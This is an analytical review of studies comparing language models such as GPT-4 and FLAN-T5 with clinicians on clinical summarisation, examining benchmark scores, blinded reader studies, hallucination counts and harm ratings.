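The study's tables give exact scores for GPT-4 and for published systems built for each dataset, but FLAN-T5's results appear only in the graphs. Several of the published systems are also small models, so their scores are relevant to how well FLAN-T5 might do.

RadAdapt, the Stanford group's earlier work on radiology reports, is built on a relative of FLAN-T5. ImpressionGPT repeatedly refines a prompt for ChatGPT. Med-PaLM M is a large medical model from Google that also handles images. ECL trains models to summarise medical questions with attention to the medical terms in them. CUED, from engineers at Cambridge University, combines several fine-tuned copies of Clinical-T5, a version of T5 trained on hospital notes.

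| Dataset | GPT-4 BLEU | GPT-4 ROUGE-L | Other system | Its BLEU | Its ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-i | 46.0 | 68.2 | ImpressionGPT | – | 65.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 29.6 | 53.8 | RadAdapt | 18.9 | 44.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 29.6 | 53.8 | ImpressionGPT | – | 47.9 |
| MIMIC-III | 11.5 | 34.5 | RadAdapt | 16.2 | 38.7 |
| MIMIC-III | 11.5 | 34.5 | Med-PaLM M | 15.2 | 32.0 |
| MeQSum | 10.7 | 37.3 | ECL (data prepared differently) | – | 50.5 |
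| ProbSum | 3.4 | 27.2 | CUED | – | 30.1 |
| ACI-Bench | 26.9 | 42.9 | ACI-Bench baseline (data prepared differently) | – | 45.6 |

On four of the six datasets, another system had a higher ROUGE-L than GPT-4. Van Veen and colleagues point out that they were not trying to achieve record scores, especially because the scores agree poorly with physicians' preferences. That is reasonable, but they used the same scores to rank GPT-4 above FLAN-T5.

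Two of the four losses are hard to interpret because ECL and the ACI-Bench baseline used differently prepared data. The ACI-Bench baseline may also be GPT-4 itself rather than a specialised system. Its MEDCON score of 57.8 matches the score Yim and colleagues reported for GPT-4 when it wrote full visit notes without examples, although the ROUGE-L scores differ slightly (45.6 against 46.0). In the Stanford study, GPT-4 with examples scored 59.9 on MEDCON, but it wrote only the assessment and plan.

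The result on CT and MRI reports deserves more attention. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *RadAdapt*, started from Clinical-T5-Large, which has 738 million parameters, and adapted it with LoRA, the form of QLoRA that leaves the original weights uncompressed. Training adjusted 2.4 million added parameters, equal to 0.32% of the model. They ran other versions of T5 on the same reports, including the 223-million-parameter FLAN-T5 base. GPT-4's scores from the later benchmark are in the last row for comparison:

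| Model | Parameters | Adaptation | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 base | 223 million | Four examples in the prompt | 8.6 | 25.0 | 87.0 |
| FLAN-T5 base | 223 million | LoRA | 13.8 | 34.4 | 89.5 |
| Clinical-T5 base | 223 million | LoRA | 14.8 | 36.8 | 89.9 |
| Clinical-T5-Large | 738 million | LoRA | 16.2 | 38.7 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4 | Not published | Examples in the prompt | 11.5 | 34.5 | 89.0 |

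A FLAN-T5 model less than a tenth the size of the one in the benchmark matched GPT-4 on ROUGE-L and scored higher on BLEU and BERTScore. For a model this small, fine-tuning helped far more than putting examples in the prompt, which was not the case for the short chest X-ray reports.

The two studies probably didn't test on the same reports, because the benchmark's 250 test reports came from a pool of 67,000, almost exactly the size of RadAdapt's training and validation sets combined (66,733). The benchmark's published tables give no margins of error for these averages. If ROUGE-L varied from report to report with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 250 reports would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. On that assumption, FLAN-T5 base and GPT-4 are indistinguishable on ROUGE-L, while Clinical-T5-Large's 4.2-point lead is probably real.

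Clinical-T5 may have had another advantage, because the MIMIC-III notes it was trained on may have included the reports that RadAdapt later used for testing. Van Veen and colleagues raised this problem themselves and repeated the comparison on 10,721 abdominal ultrasound reports from Stanford, which are not in MIMIC. Clinical-T5 base was still the best, but its lead over plain T5 on ROUGE-L fell from 2.9 points to 1.6. Some of its advantage on MIMIC-III may therefore come from training on that hospital's notes, or on the test reports themselves.

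Extra medical training did not help Alpaca when it consisted of questions and answers, as in Med-Alpaca, but it did help when the material was hospital notes and the model then learned the task from examples. *RadAdapt* also covers SciFive, a T5 trained on biomedical papers, which did slightly better than plain T5 on the CT and MRI reports but slightly worse on ultrasound.

On chest X-rays, however, GPT-4 beat the same Clinical-T5-Large by more than nine points on ROUGE-L. One possible reason is that GPT-4's examples came from a pool of 127,500 reports, and chest X-ray impressions are so short and repetitive that the closest examples may contain nearly the right answer. CT and MRI impressions are almost three times as long, so a close match is less likely.

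Differences in the data or the scoring could also account for part of the gap. *Radiology Report Summarization With Large Language Models*, from Queen's University in Canada, reports a BLEU of 31.25 for T5-Base fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR. That is higher than GPT-4's 29.6 and much higher than Clinical-T5-Large's 18.9, although T5-Base is less than a third of the size of Clinical-T5-Large and had no clinical training before fine-tuning. A better training method might explain some of the 12-point difference between the two T5 models, but different test reports or a different version of BLEU seem more likely to explain most of it. Scores from separate papers therefore can't establish which model is better on this dataset, even when both papers use the same name for it.

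Later researchers have continued to specialise models. *Improving Automatic Summarization of Radiology Reports through Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a stage of training on radiology text between general training and fine-tuning. The resulting model beat existing ones on ROUGE, which measures word overlap, and on RadGraph-F1, which compares the findings in two reports and relations such as which part of the body a finding belongs to. RadGraph-F1 is closer to a test of facts than ROUGE is, but the radiologist's impression is still used as the right answer.

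### How fair the comparison was

The models differed most obviously in context length. FLAN-T5 had room for about half of an average progress note and a third of an average conversation. If lengths were normally distributed with the published standard deviations (299 tokens for notes and 467 for conversations), about one progress note in 20 and one conversation in 60 would fit, not counting the instruction. An overall ranking that includes these tasks therefore partly measures how much text a model can accept.

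The 512-token limit comes from the length that Raffel and colleagues used to train T5. The model represents how far apart two tokens are instead of using a fixed list of positions, so it can process longer texts, though this takes more memory and may give worse results. CUED's success on ProbSum also suggests that models of this kind can write problem lists if their developers find a way to handle the length. The benchmark shows that FLAN-T5 as the Stanford team set it up was unsuited to long notes, but it is much weaker evidence about small encoder-decoder models in general.

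For a hospital choosing a product in 2023, GPT-4's long context was an advantage, and there was no reason to limit it in the comparison. The unequal conditions matter more for explaining why GPT-4 won. It differed from FLAN-T5 in its size, general training, long context and the many examples in its prompt, and the benchmark cannot separate their effects.

The different adaptation methods also make the two models harder to compare. For each note, GPT-4 received examples chosen to resemble it, while the fine-tuned FLAN-T5 received only the note. The team did not report results for a fine-tuned FLAN-T5 that also received examples. They also did not fine-tune GPT-3.5, although OpenAI began offering this as a paid service in August 2023. Either test would have helped show whether GPT-4's lead came from the model or from the examples.

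Van Veen and colleagues count as an advantage of prompting that it needs only a few examples, whereas fine-tuning typically takes hundreds or thousands. A few examples are enough for a usable summary, but GPT-4's winning scores came from using as many examples as would fit in the prompt, selected from the whole training set. To reproduce those scores, a hospital would need the same collection of old notes and summaries that it would need for fine-tuning.

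Some smaller choices may also have favored the GPT models. The team tested three temperatures on GPT-3.5 and used the best one for every model. They tried only one or two wordings of each instruction. However, hospitals can run FLAN-T5 on their own machines without sending patient records to an outside company. The team mentions control over data as a reason to fine-tune open models, but the summarisation scores don't measure it.

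GPT-4 might also have been trained on the test data, and Van Veen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside OpenAI can check. Open-i, MeQSum and ACI-Bench are free to download. The three Boston datasets require a signed data agreement, which makes their use in training less likely but still possible.

The risk of leakage differs among the freely available datasets. OpenAI has said that the great majority of GPT-4's original training data ended in September 2021, and Yim and colleagues released ACI-Bench in 2023, so those conversations were probably not in it. Open-i is much older, and GPT-4 scored highest on it. But its chest X-ray reports are short and standardised, which would produce high scores even without leakage, so the scores are weak evidence of it. Clinical-T5, one of the small models, is the only model in these comparisons known to have been trained on one of the test datasets.

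### No hallucination rate for FLAN-T5

Van Veen and colleagues did not measure how often FLAN-T5 hallucinated, changed a fact or left something out. They sent only GPT-4's summaries to physicians, and their later analysis of fabricated information and possible harm covered GPT-4 and the human experts. The study therefore doesn't show whether the small model is more or less factually accurate than GPT-4. FLAN-T5's lower MEDCON scores don't show this either, because they could reflect omissions, fabrications or correct findings that the expert had left out.

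Only one of the study's eight models was tested against medical experts. *Stanford HAI's AI can Outperform Humans in Writing Medical Summaries* (2024), an article from the university's institute for human-centered AI, can easily give the impression that all eight were, because it describes a team that adapted eight models and tested their skills against those of experts. Bednarczyk and colleagues question whether even GPT-4 outperformed the experts, because of the study's design and evaluation methods.

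*RadAdapt* describes some errors made by a small fine-tuned model, though that model was Clinical-T5-Large, not FLAN-T5. Van Veen and colleagues examined its summaries of 20 head CT reports and found four kinds of departure from the reference, the worst being invented or incorrect medical statements, but gave no count for each kind. Three radiologists also scored 20 impressions each and found them generally coherent and correct.

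The team did find that such a model could do much worse on kinds of reports it had not trained on. They trained Clinical-T5 base only on head CT reports, using a lighter method than LoRA, and its ROUGE-L fell from 35.0 on head CT to 27.5 on head MRI and 19.5 on CT of other parts of the body. The Stanford benchmark tested each fine-tuned model on the kind of report it had trained on, so it would not have revealed this kind of drop.

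In one of the radiologists' examples, a radiologist had described a faint dark area in the left frontal lobe and noted that there were no earlier scans for comparison. The model's summary was fluent but falsely described the area as "consistent with prior studies". A doctor reading the summary could mistake a possibly new abnormality for an old one.

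## Blinded comparisons of AI and clinician summaries

The Stanford paper's claim that language models can outperform medical experts is based on a reader study. In this type of study, clinicians rate or compare summaries, usually without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Later studies made similar comparisons on general-practice records and whole hospital stays, and the models did not always do better.

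### The Stanford reader study

GPT-4 was the only model Van Veen and colleagues included in their reader study. Five radiologists judged the summaries of radiology reports, and five hospitalists (internists who work in hospitals) judged the summaries of patient questions and progress notes. For each of these three tasks, all five readers saw the same 100 source notes, which the team picked at random. The team left out doctor-patient conversations because they were too long for readers to get through in large numbers.

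With each source note came two summaries in random order, one by GPT-4 and one by an expert. The team evened out capitals, punctuation and line breaks so that the formatting would not give the model away. Readers then answered three questions on a five-point scale:

- Completeness: which summary captures more of the important information?
- Correctness: which contains less false information?
- Conciseness: which contains less unimportant information?

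Readers preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of ratings and the expert's in 19%, and rated the two as equivalent in 45%. These shares appear to pool 4,500 answers across all three questions, which hides large differences between the questions. The team converted the answers to scores from −10 to 10, where a positive score favors GPT-4. With five possible answers, each step is presumably worth 5 points.

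| Task | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 2.8* | 1.7* | 0.0 |
| Patient questions | 1.6* | 0.6* | 0.6* |
| Progress notes | 2.6* | 0.4 | 0.6* |
| All three | 2.3* | 0.8* | 0.4* |

*Statistically significant (p < 0.001)

GPT-4's clearest lead was on completeness, where every reader's average favored it on every task. Its summaries were only slightly longer on average than the experts' (47 tokens versus 44 for radiology reports, 15 versus 14 for patient questions, and 29 versus 27 for problem lists), so average length does not explain the lead. But the experts' problem lists varied in length almost twice as much as GPT-4's, whose prompt asked for three to seven problems, so some of the experts' lists were probably much shorter. A doctor who deliberately named only the two most urgent problems would have lost on completeness.

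The lead on correctness was much smaller, about a sixth of a step overall. For patient questions, it came mostly from one reader, who averaged 2.0. Without that reader, the average would be about 0.2.

On progress notes, the difference in correctness between GPT-4 and the experts was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that they were equally correct. These notes were by far the longest texts in the reader study, so they come closest to the harder task of summarising a hospital stay. The margin of error is roughly 0.7 points either way, allowing for all five readers having judged the same 100 notes, so the experts could have a slight advantage or GPT-4 a somewhat larger one. The test was also one-sided, so it could detect only an advantage for GPT-4.

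For one progress note, GPT-4's problem list included eosinophilia, an excess of one type of white blood cell, although the note put that type at 0.0% of the patient's white cells. GPT-4 also missed several real problems, and the readers' average correctness score for that pair was −7.

GPT-4 and the experts tied on conciseness for radiology reports. Van Veen and colleagues think this may be because the radiology prompt specified only "minimal text", whereas the other two prompts limited the number of words or problems.

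### How far the readers agreed

Van Veen and colleagues measured agreement between readers with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when readers agree perfectly and around 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For correctness, it was 0.58 on radiology reports, 0.31 on patient questions and 0.74 on progress notes. They take the positive values as a sign that the scores are reliable.

These values describe the average of five readers, which is always steadier than one reader's opinion. If *r*₅ is the value for five readers, the value for a single reader is

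*r*₁ = *r*₅ / (5 − 4*r*₅)

Agreement between physicians works out at 0.22 for radiology reports, 0.08 for patient questions and 0.36 for progress notes. For patient questions, two physicians hardly agreed on which summary contained less false information. With so little agreement, the study can support a statement about GPT-4's average over 100 cases, but one physician's verdict on one summary is weak evidence about that summary.

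Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous source texts. One patient had written about "diabetes and neuropathy" (nerve damage), and GPT-4 repeated the phrase. The expert wrote "diabetic neuropathy", which means that the diabetes caused the nerve damage. Another patient asked about tests and where to get them, and the expert broadened the question to include treatments. GPT-4 stayed closer to the patients' words in both cases, which readers liked only some of the time.

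### Fabricated information

A preference for one summary doesn't show how many false statements either contains, so the team also looked for fabricated information. They sorted it into three types and reported the share of samples that contained each:

| Type | GPT-4 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading something ambiguous | 6% | 9% |
| Inaccuracy | 2% | 4% |
| Hallucination (not inferable from the source) | 5% | 12% |

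The preprint gives no margins of error or raw counts. If the percentages refer to all 300 pairs, GPT-4 hallucinated in about 15 summaries and the experts in about 36, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The other two comparisons would be 18 summaries against 27 and 6 against 12, and either difference could be due to chance.

The experts also had information that GPT-4 lacked, such as the images, earlier scans or direct knowledge of the patient. Some statements the team counted as the experts' hallucinations may therefore have been true but missing from the source note. In one case, an expert listed a urinary tract infection that the note didn't support, and a reader wrongly attributed it to the model. Van Veen and colleagues use the case to show that people hallucinate too. That is fair if the expert made a mistake, but the expert may have known about the infection from a laboratory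 result elsewhere in the chart. The experts who summarized patient questions had only the patient's message, so extra information can't explain their hallucinations.

GPT-4's 5% rate also comes from very short summaries, of which the longest type averaged 47 tokens. A model has more chances to make errors in longer texts, and Williams and colleagues found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits.

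### Possible harm

For the harm analysis, the team chose pairs in which one summary seemed clearly more complete or correct, meaning that at least one reader strongly preferred it or at least two slightly preferred it. The team excluded patient questions, leaving 27 pairs of radiology report summaries and 44 pairs of progress note summaries. Reviewers, who again did not know the source of each summary, imagined that a doctor had used the worse summary instead of the better one. They rated the extent of possible harm as no harm, mild or moderate harm, or severe harm or death, and its likelihood as low, medium or high.

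| | GPT-4's summaries | Experts' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of possible harm | 16% | 22% |
| Likelihood of possible harm | 12% | 14% |

The extent figures presumably include every answer above "none", and the likelihood figures every answer above "low". The team calculated the percentages over all samples, not just the selected pairs, and assumed the remaining pairs would cause no harm.

The extent figures are hard to reconstruct. If "all samples" means the 200 pairs from the two tasks, the 71 selected pairs make up 35.5%. Each pair should have only one worse summary, so the two figures should total at most 35.5%, but they total 38%. Some pairs may have counted against both summaries because readers disagreed about which was worse. As reported, the gaps are about 12 cases in 200 for extent and 4 for likelihood. Differences that small could easily be chance, so they are weak evidence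 that GPT-4's summaries were safer than the experts', though nothing in the analysis suggests they were more dangerous.

The assumption that similar summaries cause no harm is a bigger weakness, because two summaries can share a mistake. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* describes a blinded comparison of one-line patient summaries in which a reviewer rated a pair as equal although both listed a clot in one of the large veins that drain the brain. Doctors had suspected the clot, but the final MRI apparently did not show it. Under the Stanford rules, this pair would have counted as harmless. The 45% of ratings that were "equivalent" could also include pairs that were equally wrong.

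Van Veen and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They argue that a reader study isn't enough to establish safety and present their fabrication and harm analyses as the next step. The fabrication analysis gives separate error rates for the AI and the clinicians. But the harm analysis still compares one summary with the other, so it can't show how often a doctor who relied on GPT-4's summary would harm a patient.

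### Objections to the Stanford claim

Bednarczyk and colleagues question the claim that GPT-4 outperformed the experts, but most of their detailed criticism concerns the field as a whole. They searched five databases for work published between January 2019 and June 2024. All 30 studies in their review used existing records, and none tracked how a summary was used in a patient's care.

Half of the 30 studies used intensive-care data from MIMIC, a public collection from a Boston hospital. Bednarczyk and colleagues suspect that researchers choose tasks because the data are available rather than because doctors need help with them, and they call the need to automate radiology impressions debatable. Few studies had a model combine several documents about one patient, although doctors routinely do this. A model can summarize each document accurately and still put events in the wrong order or miss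 that a later note corrected an earlier one.

These objections also apply to the Stanford reader study. Its progress notes came from MIMIC, and each summary covered a single document or patient message. "Outperform medical experts" is therefore too broad for a result that covers three short tasks.

Only two of the 30 studies tested a model on data from outside its training source, and both relied on automatic scores. The summaries the Stanford readers judged did not come from such a test, because the examples given to GPT-4 came from the same datasets as the test notes.

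The Stanford study's methods were better than most. Of the 20 studies in the review that used human raters, only six reported blinding them, only four reported how far the raters agreed, and most had them assess 50 documents or fewer. The Stanford study reported both blinding and agreement and used 100 documents per task, although Bednarczyk and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 130 for testing tools that support clinical decisions. The Stanford study's harm analysis of 71 pairs was also the review's only evidence on patient safety.

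Van Veen and colleagues call it "tentative" to extend their results to other kinds of document, and note that progress notes from another hospital, or from outside intensive care, may be structured differently. They think longer records and sets of several documents would be harder to summarize, and would need models with longer contexts and better public datasets. They also acknowledge that the best summary depends on the reader, since an oncologist and a gastroenterologist may want different information about the same patient with cancer in the liver. They suggest that hospitals could handle this by choosing examples for each specialty. They leave it to studies in working clinics to determine whether GPT-4's drafts would save doctors time or improve care.

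### General-practice records

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), a London team, tested GPT-4 on longer but artificial records. They had seven general practitioners invent 70 patient records, each with ten consultations over at least two years. The invented patients matched the English population in age, sex and common diseases. GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record each summarised it in about 100 words, following the same instructions. GPT-4 got no examples. Three other doctors rated both summaries against the full record.

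The doctors' summaries scored slightly higher, averaging 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00 for GPT-4's (p = 0.02). GPT-4 had the higher average on 25 of the 70 records. Its main weakness was including unnecessary information. Raters agreed that its summaries had none in 40.5% of ratings, compared with 91.9% for the doctors' summaries. However, GPT-4 left out important information less often than the doctors did, and raters were more willing to accept its summaries for clinical use without edits. Other studies have found the same trade-off between omissions and length.

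GPT-4's summaries and the doctors' were about equally accurate. In their comments, raters pointed out 11 errors in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors', and they called only one of these a hallucination. GPT-4 had written that a doctor increased a patient's diabetes medication because the diabetes was getting worse. The record showed that the patient was tolerating the lower dose well and had not yet had the blood test that would show whether the diabetes was worse. The doctor did increase the dose, but GPT-4 invented the reason, which is easy to miss because it is plausible.

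The blinding failed because raters could tell about 90% of the time whether a human or an AI had written a summary. Prejudice for or against AI could therefore have affected their scores, and it could explain a gap as small as 0.39 points. The raters were also the seven doctors who had written the records and the human summaries, and all were authors of the paper, although none rated a summary of a record they had written or summarised. Shemtob and colleagues suggest that future studies rewrite all summaries in a common style before anyone rates them. The Stanford team did a mild version of this by tidying punctuation and line breaks, which probably worked better on a 15-word question than it would on a paragraph.

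The doctors in this study also had unusually good conditions. They took a median of seven minutes just to read a record, while a standard appointment in British general practice lasts ten minutes. Shemtob and colleagues argue that GPT-4's summaries might be better than those doctors could write on a normal working day. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The Stanford radiology impressions and problem lists came from routine care, so they were easier for GPT-4 to beat. GPT-4 was also given many examples there.

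### Discharge summaries

Comparisons on real discharge summaries come closer to the multi-document work that Bednarczyk and colleagues found missing. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 randomly chosen stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 wrote its summaries from the daily progress notes. Twenty-two blinded attending physicians rated the summaries, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025). The urgent-care journal JUCM reported that they found no significant difference in overall quality. GPT-4's summaries were more concise and coherent but less comprehensive. Despite the similar quality ratings, they also contained more errors than the physicians' summaries, according to Practical Reviews' *Potential for LLMs to Aid Clinicians by Drafting Discharge Summary Narratives*.

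A Dutch academic hospital got a similar result in April 2025 with a tool built into its record system. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight blinded clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries from several departments. Both versions had a median total score of 14 out of 15, and correctness did not differ significantly. The tool's summaries were more concise but less complete, and these two differences cancelled out in the total.

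The Dutch reviewers also stated whether they trusted each summary. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the tool's. They rejected nine of the tool's 292 summaries and trusted another 34 only in part. For a tool that runs without supervision, these 43 summaries matter more than the median score, because a doctor cannot know in advance which ones they are.

Two studies that reached the news in November 2026 were much more favorable to AI. The larger comes from Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. Its researchers had developed their prompts in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, using GPT-4 and 52 hospital stays, only nine of which they kept for testing. The follow-up, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues,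 2026), used GPT-4o mini, a smaller, cheaper OpenAI model, and 1,294 real stays. About half of the stays had a summary written by the model, and the rest had the original written by the hospital's doctors. Twelve doctors who regularly write discharge summaries rated them without knowing which were which.

Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* gives the approval rates, and Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, gives the harm ratings:

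| | GPT-4o mini | Hospital doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with minor changes at most | 92% | 70% |
| Harm score of 3 or more, account of the stay | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Harm score of 3 or more, plan and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The harm scores measure the potential for harm from missing or incorrect information. The model also did better than the doctors on accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone, by 19 to 29 percentage points. The researchers aimed to show that the model was not worse than the doctors by more than a fixed margin, and it easily met that standard.

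The doctors' low scores are as striking as the model's high ones. Raters would have asked for more than minor changes to 30% of the doctors' summaries, although these were the original summaries in the patients' records. In the Dutch study, by contrast, reviewers trusted nearly all of the physicians' summaries. The London doctors may have been more rushed, or the London raters stricter. Either way, much of the model's advantage depends on the summaries it was compared with, and the same drafts might have no advantage in a hospital with better ones.

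The London figures also show that a summary can be better than a doctor's and still be risky. Raters declined to approve only 8% of the model's summaries, yet 26.2% had a harm score of 3 or more for the account of the stay. At least 18% were therefore approved despite such a score. Minor edits may have been enough to fix some of them, but only if the doctor noticed what was wrong. Imperial College London acknowledges that the model's summaries sometimes contained incorrect information and says doctors must check every draft. Checking is a separate task that also sometimes fails in live care.

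Most of the London stays were short, with a median of three days. The other study, from Stony Brook University in New York, covered 60 internal-medicine patients who had each spent between 7 and 21 days in hospital, according to Гринько (2026) in *ИИ помог улучшить качество выписок из больницы*. The Stony Brook team used GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, more than two years after the Stanford preprint. Spangler (2026), in *Study*, reported for Newsday that physician reviewers preferred the model's summaries 95% of the time. The reviewers found these summaries easier to understand, explain to patients and use in follow-up care, and judged that they left out less clinically relevant information than the doctors' summaries.

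This preference is much stronger than the one Stanford readers showed for GPT-4, and the material was far harder. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, since the notes from a long stay would have been difficult to fit into GPT-4's original context. But the reviewers found no significant difference between the model's and the doctors' summaries in the likelihood or severity of potential harm. Sixty cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The reviewers may also have preferred the model's summaries mainly for their clarity, which makes accurate summaries more useful but also makes errors more convincing.

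## Counting hallucinations and omissions by hand

The most direct way to measure errors is to check each part of a summary against the source note. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) did this in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* and found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. Williams and colleagues found them in 42% of summaries. Both teams used the June 2023 release of GPT-4. Most of the gap arises because the first figure is a percentage of sentences and the second is a percentage of summaries.

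### How annotators count errors

The procedure usually has five steps:

1. Split the summary into units, such as sentences, sections or single facts.
2. Look for each unit in the source note. To find omissions, go in the other direction and check whether each relevant part of the note appears in the summary.
3. Label the type of error.
4. Grade the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.
5. Have a second annotator repeat the work independently, then settle disagreements by discussion or by asking a senior clinician.

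The hallucination rate can change several-fold depending on whether it is counted by sentence, statement or summary. The flawed summary of the woman with a clot in her leg had four sentences and five statements, and included one invented haematology appointment. Its hallucination rate is therefore 25% by sentence, 20% by statement and 100% by summary. If naming the wrong leg also counts as a hallucination, the first two figures double.

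The work is slow, which is why Williams and colleagues limited their study to 100 emergency visits.

### 12,999 annotated sentences

Asgari and colleagues did what they believe was the largest hand count of errors in model-written clinical notes at the time. They took transcripts from PriMock, a public set of mock primary care consultations, and had GPT-4 write a visit note from each. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes apiece, changing the prompt or the workflow each time. The 450 notes averaged 29 sentences, and the transcripts averaged 110.

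Fifty doctors checked the notes after training and a qualifying questionnaire, and were paid £5 a note. Two doctors read each note independently. For every sentence, the software highlighted the closest matches in the other document, so the doctors didn't have to search the whole transcript. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

The doctors marked 191 of the 12,999 note sentences as hallucinated, which gives the 1.47%. The team sorted these into four types:

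| Type of hallucination | What the note does | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | States something that is not in the transcript | 82 |
| Negation | Denies a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | Mixes up unrelated topics | 33 |
| Causality | Gives a cause that nobody stated | 20 |

They also marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as omitted. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. 84 of the hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the omissions (16.7%) were major. More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, and about a third concerned background such as past illnesses, medicines and allergies.

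The notes contained, on average, about 64 major omissions and 19 major hallucinations per 100 notes, so a doctor using them would more often encounter a dangerous omission. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, which holds for a single error of each kind, but there were far more omissions overall.

The team then graded the risk of the major errors with a method adapted from the safety assessment of medical devices. One scale rates how likely an error is, from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%). Another rates its possible consequence on five levels, from a minor injury or inconvenience to one patient up to the death or permanent incapacity of several patients. A grid combines the two ratings into a risk score. An error in a single patient's note could hardly ever reach the top consequence level, because the death of one patient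 is only the second-highest.

The likelihood scale also makes finer distinctions than 25 notes can support. One faulty note is 4% of the sample, and even if none of the 25 contains a given error, the true rate could be as high as 11% (with 95% confidence).

The 1.47% figure combines results from different experiments and is not the error rate of any single system. The total reaches 450 notes only if it includes an experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves and another that started from a deliberately faulty note. One unsuccessful workflow produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Without that workflow, the rate would be about 1.1%, assuming its notes were of average length.

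The 450 notes also came from far fewer than 450 consultations, because the team reused transcripts to compare prompts on the same material. The count is therefore good evidence of how GPT-4 handled those conversations under many different prompts, but weaker evidence of how it would handle new ones.

### What changing the prompt did

The experiments show how much error rates can vary when the model stays the same. Each row covers 25 notes, and a dash marks a count that the paper doesn't state in its text:

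| Prompt or workflow | All hallucinations | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt, early version | 9 | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt, revised | – | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Extract the facts first, then write the note | 54 | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Fixed data format, early version | 4 | – | 61 | 130 |
| Fixed data format, revised | 3 | 2 | 0 | 54 |

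The early structured prompt included a line telling GPT-4 that every decision was "life or death". In the revised prompt, Asgari and colleagues removed that line, made the template more detailed, and added instructions to include symptoms the patient had denied and to write "unknown" where the transcript gave no status for a problem. They aimed to change one thing at a time but changed several here, so the results don't show which change helped.

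The falls in omissions are too large to put down to chance, but the falls in hallucinations could be due to chance. If the two structured prompts were equally prone to major hallucinations, five errors would split four to one or five to zero three times out of eight. The drop from four hallucinations to three with the fixed format is even weaker evidence of an improvement.

Extracting the facts first made all the results worse. GPT-4 reduced the transcript to a list of short facts and then wrote the note from that list, so it probably couldn't recover anything it had lost or distorted in the first step. The NYU Langone tool that wrote summaries of summaries had a similar weakness.

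Asgari and colleagues describe their best results as better than human performance, comparing them with a 2022 paper by Moramarco and colleagues that reported one error and four omissions per human-written note. Notes in the revised fixed format averaged 0.12 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions. But different annotators produced the two sets of figures under different rules. In Asgari and colleagues' own experiment, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

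The team also chose its best prompts on the same consultations it used to score them. Some of the improvement may come from fitting the prompts to those consultations, and the improvement could be smaller on new ones.

All seven researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe, and one was its chief executive. Their baseline prompts came from the company's product. In a leaflet, the company describes the annotation tool, CREOLA, as a safety feature that now runs on every note. It also advertises a 75% reduction in major hallucinations, which is the drop from four to one.

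The recruited doctors made the first judgments, which gave the count some independence, but company clinicians settled the disagreements, and two employees reviewed all the annotations and scored the possible harm. The total was only 191 hallucinations, so lenient rulings on a few dozen disputed sentences would noticeably lower the rate. The consultations and prompts are public, so another team could check the result.

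### A hundred emergency visits

Williams and colleagues used real records and were not assessing a product. They drew 100 visits at random from 202,059 at the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, all by patients who were not admitted. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each turned the emergency doctor's note, typically about 800 words, into a discharge summary. The team had developed its prompt on a separate set of 100 visits, so the prompt was not tuned on the test cases.

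Two emergency-medicine residents independently checked ten parts of each summary, including the history, allergies, examination and plan. They settled disagreements between themselves or with a senior physician.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| Summaries with a hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Summaries with an omission | 47% | 50% |
| Summaries with no error | 33% | 10% |
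| Median length (words) | 235 | 370 |

GPT-4 was much more accurate than GPT-3.5. For instance, errors in the past medical history fell from 10% of summaries to 1%. The two models omitted relevant information about equally often, although GPT-3.5 used over 50% more words.

Some of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations would not occur in a hospital. The team used notes from which software had removed identifying details, along with some clinical words. In 15 cases GPT-4 filled such a gap with a guess, such as "headache". Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, report that Qwen2.5 similarly gave a patient's age as 45 where the record had a blank.

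Another 27 hallucinations were about follow-up care. GPT-4 invented specialist appointments, warnings about when to come back and instructions to continue medicines, despite a prompt to add nothing. Many of these additions were sensible for the diagnosis. When Williams and colleagues excluded the filled gaps and the invented follow-up advice, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

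Leaving out the filled gaps is fair, but the invented follow-up is harder to excuse. A family doctor who reads that rheumatology will see the patient may not make the referral, leaving the patient without one.

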